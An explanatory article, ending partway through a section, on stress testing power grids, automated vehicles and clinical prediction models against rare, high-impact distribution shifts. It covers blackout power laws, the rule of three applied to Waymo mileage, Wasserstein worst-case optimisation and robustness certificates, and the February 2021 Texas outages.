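# Stress testing power grids, autonomous vehicles and medical prediction models against rare, high-impact shifts

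## Why rare conditions can dominate the reliability of a system

Failures in power grids, driverless vehicles and clinical prediction models can injure or kill people. A power grid has to match generation to demand at every moment, across thousands of power stations and lines. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver. A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that estimates a patient's risk of a condition from measurements in the medical record. Engineers design or train all three using records of the past, and the systems tend to work well when current conditions resemble those records. Stress testing examines how they perform when conditions differ from those records.

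A few terms recur throughout the subject. The nominal distribution is the pattern of conditions seen in past data, on which a system's makers designed or trained it. A distribution shift is a change between the nominal distribution and the conditions the system meets in use. A rare scenario is a set of conditions with low probability under the nominal distribution and large consequences if it occurs. A stress test is an evaluation under deliberately severe conditions instead of typical ones. A robustness certificate goes further than a test: it is a mathematical upper bound on loss or error that holds for every condition inside a stated set ("loss" meaning any numerical score of how badly the system does). Some invented examples:

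| Term | Power grid | Automated driving system | Clinical prediction model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal distribution | Thirty years of hourly demand, weather and equipment outages | Millions of miles on dry city streets | One hospital's past patients |
| Distribution shift | Homes switch to electric heating, so winter demand rises | The service opens in a city with snow | A hospital with sicker patients adopts the model |
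| Rare scenario | A week of extreme cold that disables power stations while demand peaks | A person lying on an unlit freeway | A patient with two uncommon diseases that mask each other |
| Stress test | Simulate the loss of several large power stations on the coldest day | Simulate a child running out from behind a truck in heavy rain | Run the model on records with half the laboratory values deleted |
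| Robustness certificate | A proof that no line overloads for any demand within 5% of forecast | A proof that the car, below 30 mph, stops for any obstacle first visible at 60 metres or more | A proof that no measurement error within a stated tolerance moves the risk score by more than two points |

### Four kinds of shift

"Distribution shift" covers several different changes, and they call for different tests.

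The simplest kind of shift changes the inputs but not how they relate to the outcome. For example, a hospital starts admitting more older patients, or a robotaxi service expands into a district with more cyclists. Cases the system handles poorly then become more common, and anyone who knows the new mix can predict the new error rate by reweighting old results. If a model errs on 2% of younger patients and 10% of older ones, its average error is 2.8% when a tenth of admissions are older patients and 6% when half are.

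The relation between inputs and outcome can also change. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, the same weekday and temperature no longer implied the same electricity demand as before. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) recount in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* that well-calibrated demand models then made errors several times their usual size. Reweighting the old records does not help, because they reflect the earlier relation between inputs and demand.

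A change in the dependence between components is harder to notice, because each component can look normal by itself. Suppose two power stations are each out of service 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are out together for one hour in 10,000. If a single cause, such as a frozen gas supply, causes every outage at both, they are out together for one hour in 100. Each station's record is the same in both cases, but the risk of losing both stations is 100 times higher when they share a cause. With five stations, the risk of losing all of them is 100 million times higher. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and the Texas blackout of February 2021 is an example.

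Finally, the system may meet conditions that are absent from the data. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, notes that the cities behind its published safety figures have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own miles nor the human miles it compares them with include snow. Reweighting those miles cannot show how the system would perform in snow. Testers have to get information about such conditions from a simulator, physics, another city's records, or expert judgement.

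Real disasters tend to mix these. In a position paper, Zhao and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that the usual robustness tests for forecasting models miss most of the mixture, because those tests add random noise to clean data, delete values at random, or apply small worst-case perturbations. Independent noise has no onset, peak or decay, and it does not spread from a faulty sensor to the decisions downstream. The two power stations support the point about dependence, because adding independent outages to each station would never reproduce the frozen gas pipe.

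### The expected-harm argument

The claim that rare conditions matter most is common in the technical literature. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) opens by saying that in autonomous vehicles, power systems and healthcare, the most consequential outcomes come from low-probability, high-impact scenarios at the edge of the data. But the paper uses this claim to motivate a mathematical method and supports it with only one citation per sector. Its experiments use synthetic data and standard image collections, which leaves open when the claim is true.

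Start from expected harm, which is the sum, over all conditions, of probability times consequence:

expected harm = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

A rare condition has a small probability p, but it can still dominate this sum if its consequence c is large enough. The tail (the rare, extreme end of the distribution) dominates when consequences grow faster than probabilities fall as conditions become more severe.

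Two imaginary grids have outages of four sizes, each ten times the size of the one before. Each step up in size makes an outage five times rarer on Grid A and twenty times rarer on Grid B.

| Customers cut off | Grid A: outages per year | Grid A: expected customers cut off per year | Grid B: outages per year | Grid B: expected customers cut off per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
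| 10,000 | 20 | 200,000 | 5 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 400,000 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 800,000 | 0.0125 | 12,500 |
| All sizes | 124.8 | 1,500,000 | 105.3 | 187,500 |

On Grid A, million-customer outages are fewer than 1% of events but cause 53% of the harm. On Grid B, the smallest outages cause 53% of the harm and the largest cause 7%. Both grids have the same number of small outages, so an observer who saw only those couldn't tell the grids apart. Grid A also has about a 45% chance of having no million-customer outages in a given year, assuming they occur independently. An engineer who had data only from such a year would estimate the expected harm at less than half its true value.

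The example generalises to the many natural and technical quantities that follow a power law, in which the probability density of an event of size x is proportional to x^(−a) for some exponent a. If harm is proportional to size, the harm from events between x and 10x is proportional to x^(2−a), so each tenfold band contributes 10^(2−a) times as much as the band below it. The biggest events dominate if a is below 2, every band contributes equally if a is 2, and the contributions shrink as events grow if a is above 2. Grid A corresponds to an exponent of 1.7 and Grid B to one of 2.3.

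### What blackout records show

Blackouts are a good test because people have recorded their sizes for decades. Carreras, Dobson, Newman and colleagues found that unserved energy, the electricity customers would have used without the outage, has a power-law-like tail in North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998, with an exponent between 1.3 and 2.0. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) includes this range in a survey of such studies, along with exponents of about 1.6 for New Zealand and 1.8 for China. For lost power instead of lost energy, the survey lists 2.0 for North America and 1.7 for Norway. Seven years of European data gave 1.7 for energy and 2.1 for power.

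Most of these numbers fall in the range where large events cause most of the harm, but they are close enough to the threshold that the differences between them matter. At 1.3, each tenfold band of event size accounts for five times the harm of the band below it. At 1.7 it accounts for twice as much, and at 2.1 about a fifth less.

*Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* concludes from North American data for 1984 to 2002 that large blackouts carry much more total risk than small ones. In those data, the chance of a blackout larger than x falls roughly as 1/x, which corresponds to a density exponent a of 2. If harm is proportional to size, that exponent gives each size band, such as each doubling, an equal share of the risk. The paper's conclusion must therefore depend either on where the line between large and small is drawn or on costs that grow faster than size. Faster-growing costs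 are quite plausible, because a blackout that covers a whole region leaves no neighbour to send help, and one that lasts for days outlasts batteries and backup generators. If cost grows as x^b, large events dominate whenever a is below 1 + b, so with a at 2 they dominate when b is above 1.

The exponents themselves should be treated with caution. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found that the power law describes only the upper end of the European record: 15% of events by energy not supplied, 17% by restoration time, and under 10% by lost power, which came to 57 events. An exponent of 2.1 estimated from 57 events has a standard error of about 0.15, so it could easily be 1.9, and the average blackout size is finite only if the density exponent is above 2. When size means the number of customers affected, the exponent does seem to be above 2. According to *Emergence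 of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020), a naive fit to all the data implies an infinite average, but modern methods that concentrate on the largest events clearly indicate a finite one. The same paper attributes the tail to the sizes of cities, because a failing grid breaks into islands and the largest city on the island determines how many people lose power.

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the distribution. In *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) contrast the power-law findings with later studies in which cascading failures end in either very small or very large blackouts, with few in between. They try to reconcile the two by varying how much overload the lines in a model grid tolerate and the rules by which overloaded lines fail. If the later studies are right, it would be harder to learn about large blackouts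 from medium-sized ones, because there would be few medium-sized ones to study.

The blackout record shows that large blackouts are far more frequent than a thin-tailed distribution would allow. If blackout sizes follow a power law with a density exponent of 2, blackouts above ten times a given size are one-tenth as frequent as those above that size. Under an exponential distribution, blackouts above ten times the average size are about 8,000 times rarer than those above the average. Planners who assume an exponential distribution will therefore badly underestimate how often large blackouts occur. It is less clear whether large blackouts outweigh all the others combined, because that depends on how one measures their cost and on exponents that cannot be estimated precisely from a few dozen events.

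### When common conditions matter more

The argument fails when the tail is thin, as on Grid B, or when small errors are common enough. Suppose a clinical model scores 100,000 patients a year. It is slightly off for everyone, causing 0.01 units of harm per patient, and badly wrong for one patient in 10,000, causing 20 units each. The small errors add up to 1,000 units of harm a year and the large ones to 200, so a hospital that spent its whole safety budget on the rare patients would be addressing the smaller source of harm.

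Medicine and driving also differ from power grids in how much harm a single failure can do. One blackout can affect a million customers, but one wrong medical prediction affects one patient, and most crashes involve only a few people. The case for worrying about rare conditions in these two sectors therefore depends heavily on the chance that many failures share a cause. Every car in a fleet may run the same software, and every ward in a hospital may use the same model, so a condition that makes one copy fail may make them all fail on the same day.

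### Why waiting for data does not work

Measuring the rarest harms by running a system and counting its failures takes a very long time, so special methods can be useful.

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently, and that n trials pass without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the failure rate at which a clean run would be just barely believable, in the sense of having a 5% chance:

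(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence

p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A model that misses nobody among 300 patients with an unusual condition may still miss one in 100 such patients. A grid that goes thirty winters without collapsing may still collapse about once every ten years on average.

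*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an autonomous fleet must drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

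That requirement assumes no deaths at all. A single death raises it to about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Showing that a fleet is 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, takes 11 billion miles. The human rate used as the benchmark also changes over time. It was 1.73 in 1994, and *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* (Kalra, 2017) gave it as 1.12 for 2015.

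Ten years later, Waymo has driven the first of these distances. It counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), a short Chinese business news item from 观点新媒体, reports that Alphabet's chief executive put the total at more than 300 million in October. By the rule of three, 300 million miles without a death would put an upper limit of 1.0 per 100 million miles on the death rate, just under the human figure.

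That counts as a pass only if the miles were driven without a death, and Waymo's dashboard does not report deaths separately. It includes them in "serious injury or worse". Waymo says its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. Its city totals through March 2026 add up to 220.6 million miles, so the fleet added about 51 million in the following three months. At that pace, reaching 8.8 billion miles would take roughly another 40 years, though the pace has been rising.

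For more common harms, enough miles have accumulated to measure an improvement. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 161 million miles to show a 20% improvement in reported injuries. Waymo has driven well beyond that and reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. But the fleet had to carry passengers on public roads to gather this evidence, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what could be established beforehand.

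The rule of three also assumes that every mile is a draw from the same distribution by the same system, and driving more miles does not make that true. In an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT points out that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so old miles describe a somewhat different car. The roads change too. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets because the company has few freeway miles. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective measures. The company says the latest incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo's good average is compatible with the ban because the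 two concern different conditions.

### Three questions for a stress test

If records cannot settle the matter, testers have to construct severe conditions themselves. What they learn depends on which of three questions they put.

Estimating how often a system fails requires the probabilities of different conditions as well as the system's results under them. Simulation can cover rare events much faster than road testing by generating them more often than they occur and then reweighting the results (importance sampling). But the estimated failure rate is only as accurate as the probabilities used. If a simulator treats two power stations as independent when they share a gas pipe, it will underestimate how often both fail together, and more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

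Stress tests can also examine how badly a system can fail. Testers search for the most damaging conditions, or the most damaging distribution of conditions, within some limit on how far these may depart from the nominal ones. The search produces a scenario and a loss, but not an estimate of how often the scenario occurs. The loss is only a lower bound on the worst case within that limit. If a search finds a set of outages that overloads a line by 8%, the worst case is at least 8%, and a better search might find 15%. A search that finds no damaging conditions may have missed them.

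Ruling out failure within stated limits requires a robustness certificate, which bounds the worst case from above. Suppose a proof shows that no combination of outages in the same set overloads the line by more than 20%. Since the search found an overload of 8%, the true worst case is between 8% and 20%. If the line tolerates a 25% overload, engineers can rule out failure from that set. If it tolerates only 10%, they need to search further or tighten the proof. Conditions outside the set remain untested. The bounds also don't measure how often an overload would happen. An overload that requires five power stations to trip at once could happen once in a millennium, or once in a decade if a single pipeline feeds all five.

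## Generating a worst-case distribution by optimisation

A company can stress-test a model that forecasts electricity demand by searching for the distribution of days that gives the highest average forecast error, among all distributions within a stated distance of the one seen in the past. The result is the worst-case distribution, and the stated distance is the shift budget. The company could instead search for the single imaginable day with the worst forecast, but that day might be too unusual to plan around. Distributionally robust optimisation is the branch of mathematics used to find worst-case distributions and train models to do well under them.

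Ordinary training chooses the model settings θ that give the lowest average loss on the nominal distribution P. Write ℓ(θ, v) for the loss on a data point v, and E for an average. The robust version is a min-max problem:

min over θ of [ max over Q of E ℓ(θ, v) ], where v follows Q and Q lies within distance δ of P

The inner part finds the distribution Q that gives a model its highest expected loss, and the outer part picks the model for which this worst-case loss is lowest. Testing a finished model requires only the inner part. If the budget δ is zero, Q must equal P and the problem reduces to ordinary training.

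### Distance as the cost of moving data

The Wasserstein distance measures how far data points have to move to turn one distribution into another. Pair each point x of P with a point v of Q, square the distance between them, and average over all the pairs. The squared Wasserstein distance is the lowest average that any pairing achieves:

W(P, Q)² = min over pairings of E‖v − x‖²

In a record of ten winter days, making the coldest day 10 degrees colder gives a mean squared change of 10²/10 = 10, which is a distance of √10, or about 3.2 degrees. Making all ten days 3.2 degrees colder gives the same distance. A limit of 3.2 degrees therefore allows one extremely cold day or a generally colder winter, and the optimisation finds whichever does more damage.

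The budget also covers changes in dependence. The two power stations in the earlier example are each out of service 1% of the time. If switching one station on or off counts as a distance of 1, turning independent outages into fully shared ones has a squared distance of 0.0198, because it changes one station's state in 1.98% of hours. The same budget could instead turn every hour in which one station was out alone into an hour in which both are out, which raises joint outages from 0.01% of hours to 1.99%. Even a small budget can therefore include a common-cause failure, but the distance is the same whether or not anything physical could cause it.

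### From a budget to a transport map

A hard limit on distance is awkward to compute with. Cheng and colleagues charge a price for distance instead, so that the inner problem becomes

max over Q of [ E ℓ(θ, v) − W(P, Q)²/(2γ) ]

The penalty parameter γ controls how strongly the optimisation penalises moving Q away from P. A smaller γ means a heavier penalty, which keeps Q closer to P. The user chooses γ beforehand and learns how far Q has moved only after running the optimisation.

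The next step replaces the unknown distribution with an unknown map. If P has a density, meaning that it spreads its probability smoothly instead of in lumps, a theorem by the mathematician Yann Brenier lets the optimisation send each ordinary point x to a single destination T(x), with no need to split it between several. The full problem is then

min over θ of [ max over T of E( ℓ(θ, T(x)) − ‖T(x) − x‖²/(2γ) ) ]

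For a fixed model, the search over all possible distributions splits into a separate small problem for each record x, which is to find its best destination. That destination is the place where moving x any further would add less to the loss than to the penalty for moving it.

An older, nested approach solves all of these small problems nearly to completion before each update of the model. Cheng and colleagues take one step on each side per round:

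1. Start each moving point v at its original record x.
2. Move the point: v ← v + η [ ∂ℓ/∂v − (v − x)/γ ]. The first term pushes it towards higher loss and the second pulls it back towards the record.
3. Update the model: θ ← θ − τ × (the average of ∂ℓ/∂θ over the moved points).
4. Train a neural network to imitate the moves, by minimising the average squared distance between its output for x and the current v.

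Here η and τ are step sizes, and the rounds repeat until the gradients are close to zero. In the version the theory covers, steps 2 and 3 both use the previous round's values. An alternating version updates the model using the newly moved points instead.

Without step 4, the method would produce harmful versions of only the training records. The network extends the map to records it has never seen, producing a harmful version of each without a new search, so a tester can generate as many severe cases as there are ordinary records to start from.

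The method needs a loss that changes smoothly with the data, because step 2 follows a gradient. Many neural networks have such a loss, but a grid simulator in which relays suddenly disconnect lines does not. The state of equipment that is either on or off also has no probability density. Engineers would have to replace both the simulator's loss and these on/off states with smoother approximations before they could use these updates on a power grid.

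### A worked example

Let the model be fixed, let the loss be v²/2, and let the nominal data follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One could read v as the temperature's deviation from the seasonal norm, with harm growing in both directions. Set γ = 0.5. The best destination for a point x maximises

v²/2 − (v − x)²

The derivative is v − 2(v − x), or 2x − v, which is zero at v = 2x. The second derivative is −1, so this is a maximum, and the map is T(x) = 2x. The small steps converge to the same point. With η = 0.4, a point that starts at 1 moves to 1.4, 1.64 and 1.78, approaching 2.

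Doubling every point turns N(0, 1) into N(0, 4), which has twice the standard deviation, and raises the expected loss from 0.5 to 2. The average squared move is E(2x − x)² = 1, so the worst-case distribution lies at distance 1 from the nominal one. Deviations of more than 4 in either direction occur about once in 16,000 draws under the nominal distribution and about once in 22 under the worst-case one. This calculation is not evidence that the climate will shift in this way.

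For other values of γ below 1, the map is T(x) = x/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the distribution from distance 1 to distance 9. At γ = 1 or above, moving a point outward always adds more loss than penalty, so the points move out to infinity and no finite worst case exists. This happens only because distance is penalised instead of capped. With a hard budget δ, the worst expected loss is (1 + δ)²/2, which is finite for every δ, and the matching penalty parameter, γ = δ/(1 + δ), is always below 1. Guessing γ could easily produce a shift that is trivially small or absurdly large.

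### The certificate from the dual form

The map produces a harmful distribution, but not an upper bound on the harm. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, derived one from the dual form of the problem, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over prices. (Their γ multiplies the cost, so it corresponds to 1/(2γ) here.) Define the best penalised loss that any destination can give a point x:

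φ(x) = max over v of [ ℓ(v) − ‖v − x‖²/(2γ) ]

Since φ(x) is a maximum, every pair of points x and v satisfies

ℓ(v) ≤ φ(x) + ‖v − x‖²/(2γ)

Now take any distribution Q within distance δ of P, pair its points with those of P in the cheapest way, and average both sides. The average squared distance is at most δ², which gives

E ℓ(v) ≤ E φ(x) + δ²/(2γ)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on Q, so it bounds the expected loss under every distribution within the budget and serves as a robustness certificate. The bound holds for any positive γ, and the duality theorem that Sinha and colleagues build on shows that the lowest such bound over all γ equals the true worst case.

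In the worked example, φ(x) = (2x)²/2 − (2x − x)² = x², which averages 1. At δ = 1 the second term is also 1, so the certificate is 2. The certificate is tight because the distribution N(0, 4) reaches a loss of 2 at that distance. At other distances, a certificate computed with γ = 0.5 remains valid but is looser.

| Distance δ | True worst expected loss, (1 + δ)²/2 | Certificate with γ = 0.5, 1 + δ² |
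|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 |

Recomputing with γ = 2/3 would make it exact at distance 2.

The certificate depends on φ(x) being the true maximum. If the search for v stops at a lower peak, φ(x) is too small, and the upper bound may lie below the real worst case. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by requiring a smooth loss and a penalty high enough that each point's problem has a single peak. In the worked example, that means γ below 1. For neural networks built from ReLUs, a common kind of unit with a sharp corner in its response, they prove that finding the maximum is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work for all such networks. They used smooth units instead, but in their test on handwritten digits the condition still held for only 98% of the training images.

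A high penalty also keeps the shift small. Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for small to moderate amounts of robustness. At large budgets their method becomes a heuristic like the alternatives, and it performed worse than they did against large perturbations. This is a problem for stress testing against rare events, because a freak winter or an unfamiliar city is likely to be a large shift.

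The certificate above averages φ over the whole nominal distribution, but a tester has only a sample of n records. To account for this, Sinha and colleagues add an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the bound then holds with a chosen probability. They warn that the resulting bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit the error term from their plots of the certificate. Without that term, the certificate still covers shifts away from the sampled records but provides less information about the population they came from.

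### What the generator's theory and experiments show

To reach larger shifts, Cheng and colleagues allow any value of γ in their theory, in exchange for a weaker guarantee. They prove that the updates approach a stationary point, a combination of map and model at which both gradients are zero. Halving the remaining gradient takes about four times as many rounds. A stationary point need not be the worst case, and the abstract's phrase "global convergence" normally means convergence from any starting point. One of the theorems assumes in effect that each point has a single best destination and no lower local maxima. Under that assumption, the map approaches the true worst case for its model. Where the assumption fails, the method gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

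The theory also assumes that the nominal distribution is fully known. It leaves out the error from a finite sample and the error from approximating the map with a neural network. Both errors matter most in the tail. If a utility's data contain three severe cold spells, the map for severe cold depends on those three, however smoothly the updates converge.

The smallest experiment used 200 points in a two-dimensional square and a simple regression model. At γ = 0.5, both methods reached the same stationary point, but the one-step method needed 751 evaluations of the gradient used to move the points, 30% fewer than the nested method's 1,078. The nested method needed up to eight evaluations per round at first, but soon needed only about one because it reused its previous answers as starting points. It also needed more evaluations in total at γ = 1. The saving is modest on a problem this easy,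 and the ability to handle new data is the bigger advance.

In the other experiments, Cheng and colleagues used 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and 2,000 photographs of objects and animals from CIFAR-10. For each collection, they first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from it. They then moved these lists, which had 32 numbers for digits and 256 for photographs, instead of the pixels. Distance between such lists tracks visible differences better than distance between pixels does. They trained the autoencoders on the full training sets of 60,000 digits and 50,000 photographs, so the method relied on far more data than the 1,000 or 2,000 images it moved.

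The gradients fell steadily, and the network learned to imitate the moves at about the same pace. When applied to test images, the network gradually turned them into different-looking digits and objects that the original classifier mislabelled. These results show that the optimisation runs and that the network extends to new images, but not that the retrained classifier is safer, because the labels in the pictures come from the classifier before robust training. The pictures show the image that changed the most in each of five classes.

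The loss assumes that an image keeps its original label after the map changes it. If the map changes a 4 until people would read it as a 9, a classifier that answers "9" is right, and the high loss comes from the wrong label rather than a weakness in the classifier. A grid study could similarly produce an impossible "worst case", such as record solar output at midnight. A high loss is worth acting on only if the generated condition could happen and the recorded outcome still fits it.

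None of the experiments involves a power grid, a vehicle or a patient, so each sector would need its own tests to show that the generated conditions are possible and informative.

### Reweighting and generative budgets

Other definitions of distance give different worst cases. Divergences, of which the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the best known, compare the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same condition. The usual divergence budgets exclude any condition with zero probability in the nominal data, so with a finite record the optimisation can only reweight existing cases. If the largest loss in the record is 10, no reweighting can raise the average loss above 10.

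The two power stations show how restrictive reweighting can be. At one joint outage in 10,000 hours, a year's record of 8,760 hours has about a 42% chance of containing no joint outage (treating hours as independent). If the record contains none, reweighting cannot produce one, whereas a Wasserstein budget allows an hour with one outage to be moved to a nearby state with two. But reweighting takes little compute, uses only cases that actually happened, and suits a shift towards a new mix of familiar cases, such as a hospital admitting more older patients.

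Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, first train a generative model, which produces new data resembling its training data, on the nominal records. Their method, GAS-DRO, then alternates between two steps. It adjusts the generator to make its output as harmful as possible to a forecasting model, then trains the forecasting model on that output. The adjusted generator must still reconstruct the nominal records to within a set error, which is the shift budget. The algorithm raises the penalty for reconstruction error when the generator exceeds this limit and lowers it when the error is below the limit.

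Up to terms that don't depend on the altered settings, the reconstruction limit also bounds a Kullback–Leibler divergence taken in the opposite direction from the usual one. This divergence penalises a generator that stops producing conditions found in the record, but allows the generator to add conditions that the record lacks. The hope is that the new conditions will be realistic because the generator has learned what real data look like. Like Cheng and colleagues, Wen and Yang prove convergence to approximately stationary points.

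Their main experiment is closer to the power sector. They trained models on 2023 and 2024 data from one Californian grid area to forecast carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity. They then tested the models on 14 other datasets, covering the same area in 2021 and 2022, and Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom in each year from 2021 to 2024.

| Training method | Average squared error | Error on the worst of the 14 sets |
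|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein budget | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| Kullback–Leibler budget | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Ordinary training plus generated data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

GAS-DRO cut the average error by 64%. But adding generated data without a worst-case search cut it by 40%, so much of the benefit may come from having more varied data. The Wasserstein method performed worst of the robust methods and took the longest to train, at 2,896 seconds compared with 149 for the Kullback–Leibler method and 1,897 for GAS-DRO. Wen and Yang suggest that it trained against distributions too extreme to be useful. But they used an approximation from 2017 and did not test the generator of Cheng and colleagues, so their table doesn't show which of the two newer methods is better.

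Wen and Yang tuned the budget, along with the settings of the rival methods, for the best average performance on validation data. With a smaller budget the forecaster generalised poorly, and with a larger one it was trained to handle irrelevant conditions and lost accuracy on real ones. A utility preparing for a winter unlike any on record has no validation data from that winter to tune the budget on. The search will also underestimate the loss if the generator can't produce anything close to the true worst conditions. For example, the training data for a generator trained on mild winters may include no cases of gas supplies freezing. Wen and Yang derive an extra error term to account for this limit on the generator.

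### Mathematical budgets or named scenarios

Zhao and colleagues object to small worst-case perturbations as "mathematical objects without physical meaning". They want every parameter of a stress test to be a quantity that an expert in the field recognises, such as the size of a shock or the rate of sensor failure. Their argument extends to Wasserstein budgets, though they don't mention these by name. A grid operator can prepare for a three-day freeze, but it is hard to know how to prepare for a distribution at distance 0.3.

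A proposed alternative is to use named scenarios with explicit parameters. A test starts from an ordinary record, and a "failure operator" changes it by stated amounts. In a hypothetical test of a demand forecasting model, it might lower the temperature by 15 degrees over twelve hours, hold it there for three days, and remove a fifth of the sensor readings from the second day on. The tester reports the error together with those numbers, then varies them one at a time. If the error stays small down to 12 degrees below normal but rises sharply at 13, the grid operator knows how cold it can get before the forecasts become unreliable.

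Zhao and colleagues require the parameters to be interpretable, to combine (a freeze with a sensor failure, for example), to describe a mechanism rather than only a statistic, and to make the test predictably harder as they increase. The scenarios should cover brief events and lasting changes, both in single variables and in several that interact. The paper proposes this framework but does not build a benchmark, so it is not yet clear how well it works or who would agree on the catalogue of scenarios.

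They also answer some objections they chose themselves. One is that synthetic scenarios are less real than historical disasters. They reply that disasters are too few to cover the possibilities, and that a scenario is realistic if it preserves the structure of the real event. Another is that developers will tune models to the published parameters. They reply that a benchmark can hold back some combinations. This would catch a model that had memorised particular tests, but not one that handled every combination of the listed hazards and failed on an unlisted one.

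This last weakness is the main argument for mathematical budgets, because an optimiser can find harmful combinations that nobody has thought to name. The user can also make the budget meaningful by building physical knowledge into the cost of each movement, though someone has to specify that cost correctly. Sinha and colleagues set an infinite cost on changing an image's label, and note that the same device can confine changes to one small region of an image. A grid engineer could likewise forbid solar output at night, or set a low cost for temperatures falling across a whole region and a high cost for them falling in one town.

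One can also interpret a budget by comparing it with real shifts. Wen and Yang report Wasserstein distances from their Californian training data of 0.02 for the same area in 2022, 0.12 for that area in 2021, and 0.31 for Queensland in 2021. A budget of 0.3 would then mean "about as different as Queensland in 2021". But distance alone is a poor guide to harm in the same data, because the direction of a shift matters as well as its size. Texas in 2024 and the Californian area in 2021 were both at 0.12, yet the ordinary model's error was 59% higher in Texas. Error was also larger for Queensland in 2023, at 0.20, than for Queensland in 2021, at 0.31.

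The two approaches are compatible, since an optimiser can search over the named parameters. It would vary the depth of the freeze, its duration and the share of failed sensors, rather than individual readings, and keep each parameter within a range that meteorologists and engineers consider possible. It would produce a scenario that an operator can check, such as a four-day freeze in which sensors fail on the second night. The search would still miss any hazard that no parameter represents.

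## Texas, February 2021: cold outside the planning range

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves about 26 million people and carries some 90% of the state's demand. Before the winter of 2020–21, it checked the grid on paper against several scenarios, each with its own figures for demand, power station outages and wind. In February 2021 a long spell of cold, now called Winter Storm Uri, brought higher demand and far more outages than the most extreme of those scenarios. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and the whole grid came within minutes of a possible collapse.

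The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, investigated the outages together. Their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), covers both ERCOT's plan and what happened. ERCOT expected to have 82,513 MW of capacity before accounting for outages.

| Megawatts | Normal winter peak | Most extreme scenario | February 2021 |
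|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 57,699 | 67,208 | 76,819 (estimate of demand without power cuts) |
| Capacity out of service | 8,616 | 13,953 | 34,000 (average over two days) |
| Result | 16,198 to spare | 1,352 to spare | Up to 20,000 of demand cut off |

Demand exceeded the extreme scenario by about 9,600 MW and outages exceeded it by about 20,000 MW, so outages accounted for roughly two-thirds of the combined error. ERCOT had set the scenario's outage figure at the 95th percentile of expected outages, which was lower than the outages in a cold spell ten years earlier. *Review of February 2021 Extreme Cold Weather Event* (Magness, 2021), a presentation by ERCOT's then chief executive, shows that 14,702 MW failed at once in February 2011.

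ERCOT also had a low-wind scenario, which removed a further 5,279 MW, but it never combined this with extreme demand and extreme outages. Adding these existing scenarios together would have shown a deficit of 3,927 MW. ERCOT could therefore have foreseen power cuts, though not on the scale that followed.

The weather had precedents. ERCOT's *Texas Climate 101* (2021) lists five winters since the 1890s, including 2021, with extreme, prolonged cold across the whole region, or about one every 25 years. But the one before 2021 was 31 years earlier. The demand forecasts, including the one for a one-in-ten winter, relied on recent winters, most of them mild.

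### The night of 15 February

A grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz in North America, falls when generation drops below demand. If it stays too low for too long, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. ERCOT kept 2,300 MW of fast reserves to guard against this. It chose that amount in 1988 to cover the simultaneous loss of a nuclear unit and the next largest unit. This criterion is stricter than the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single major component.

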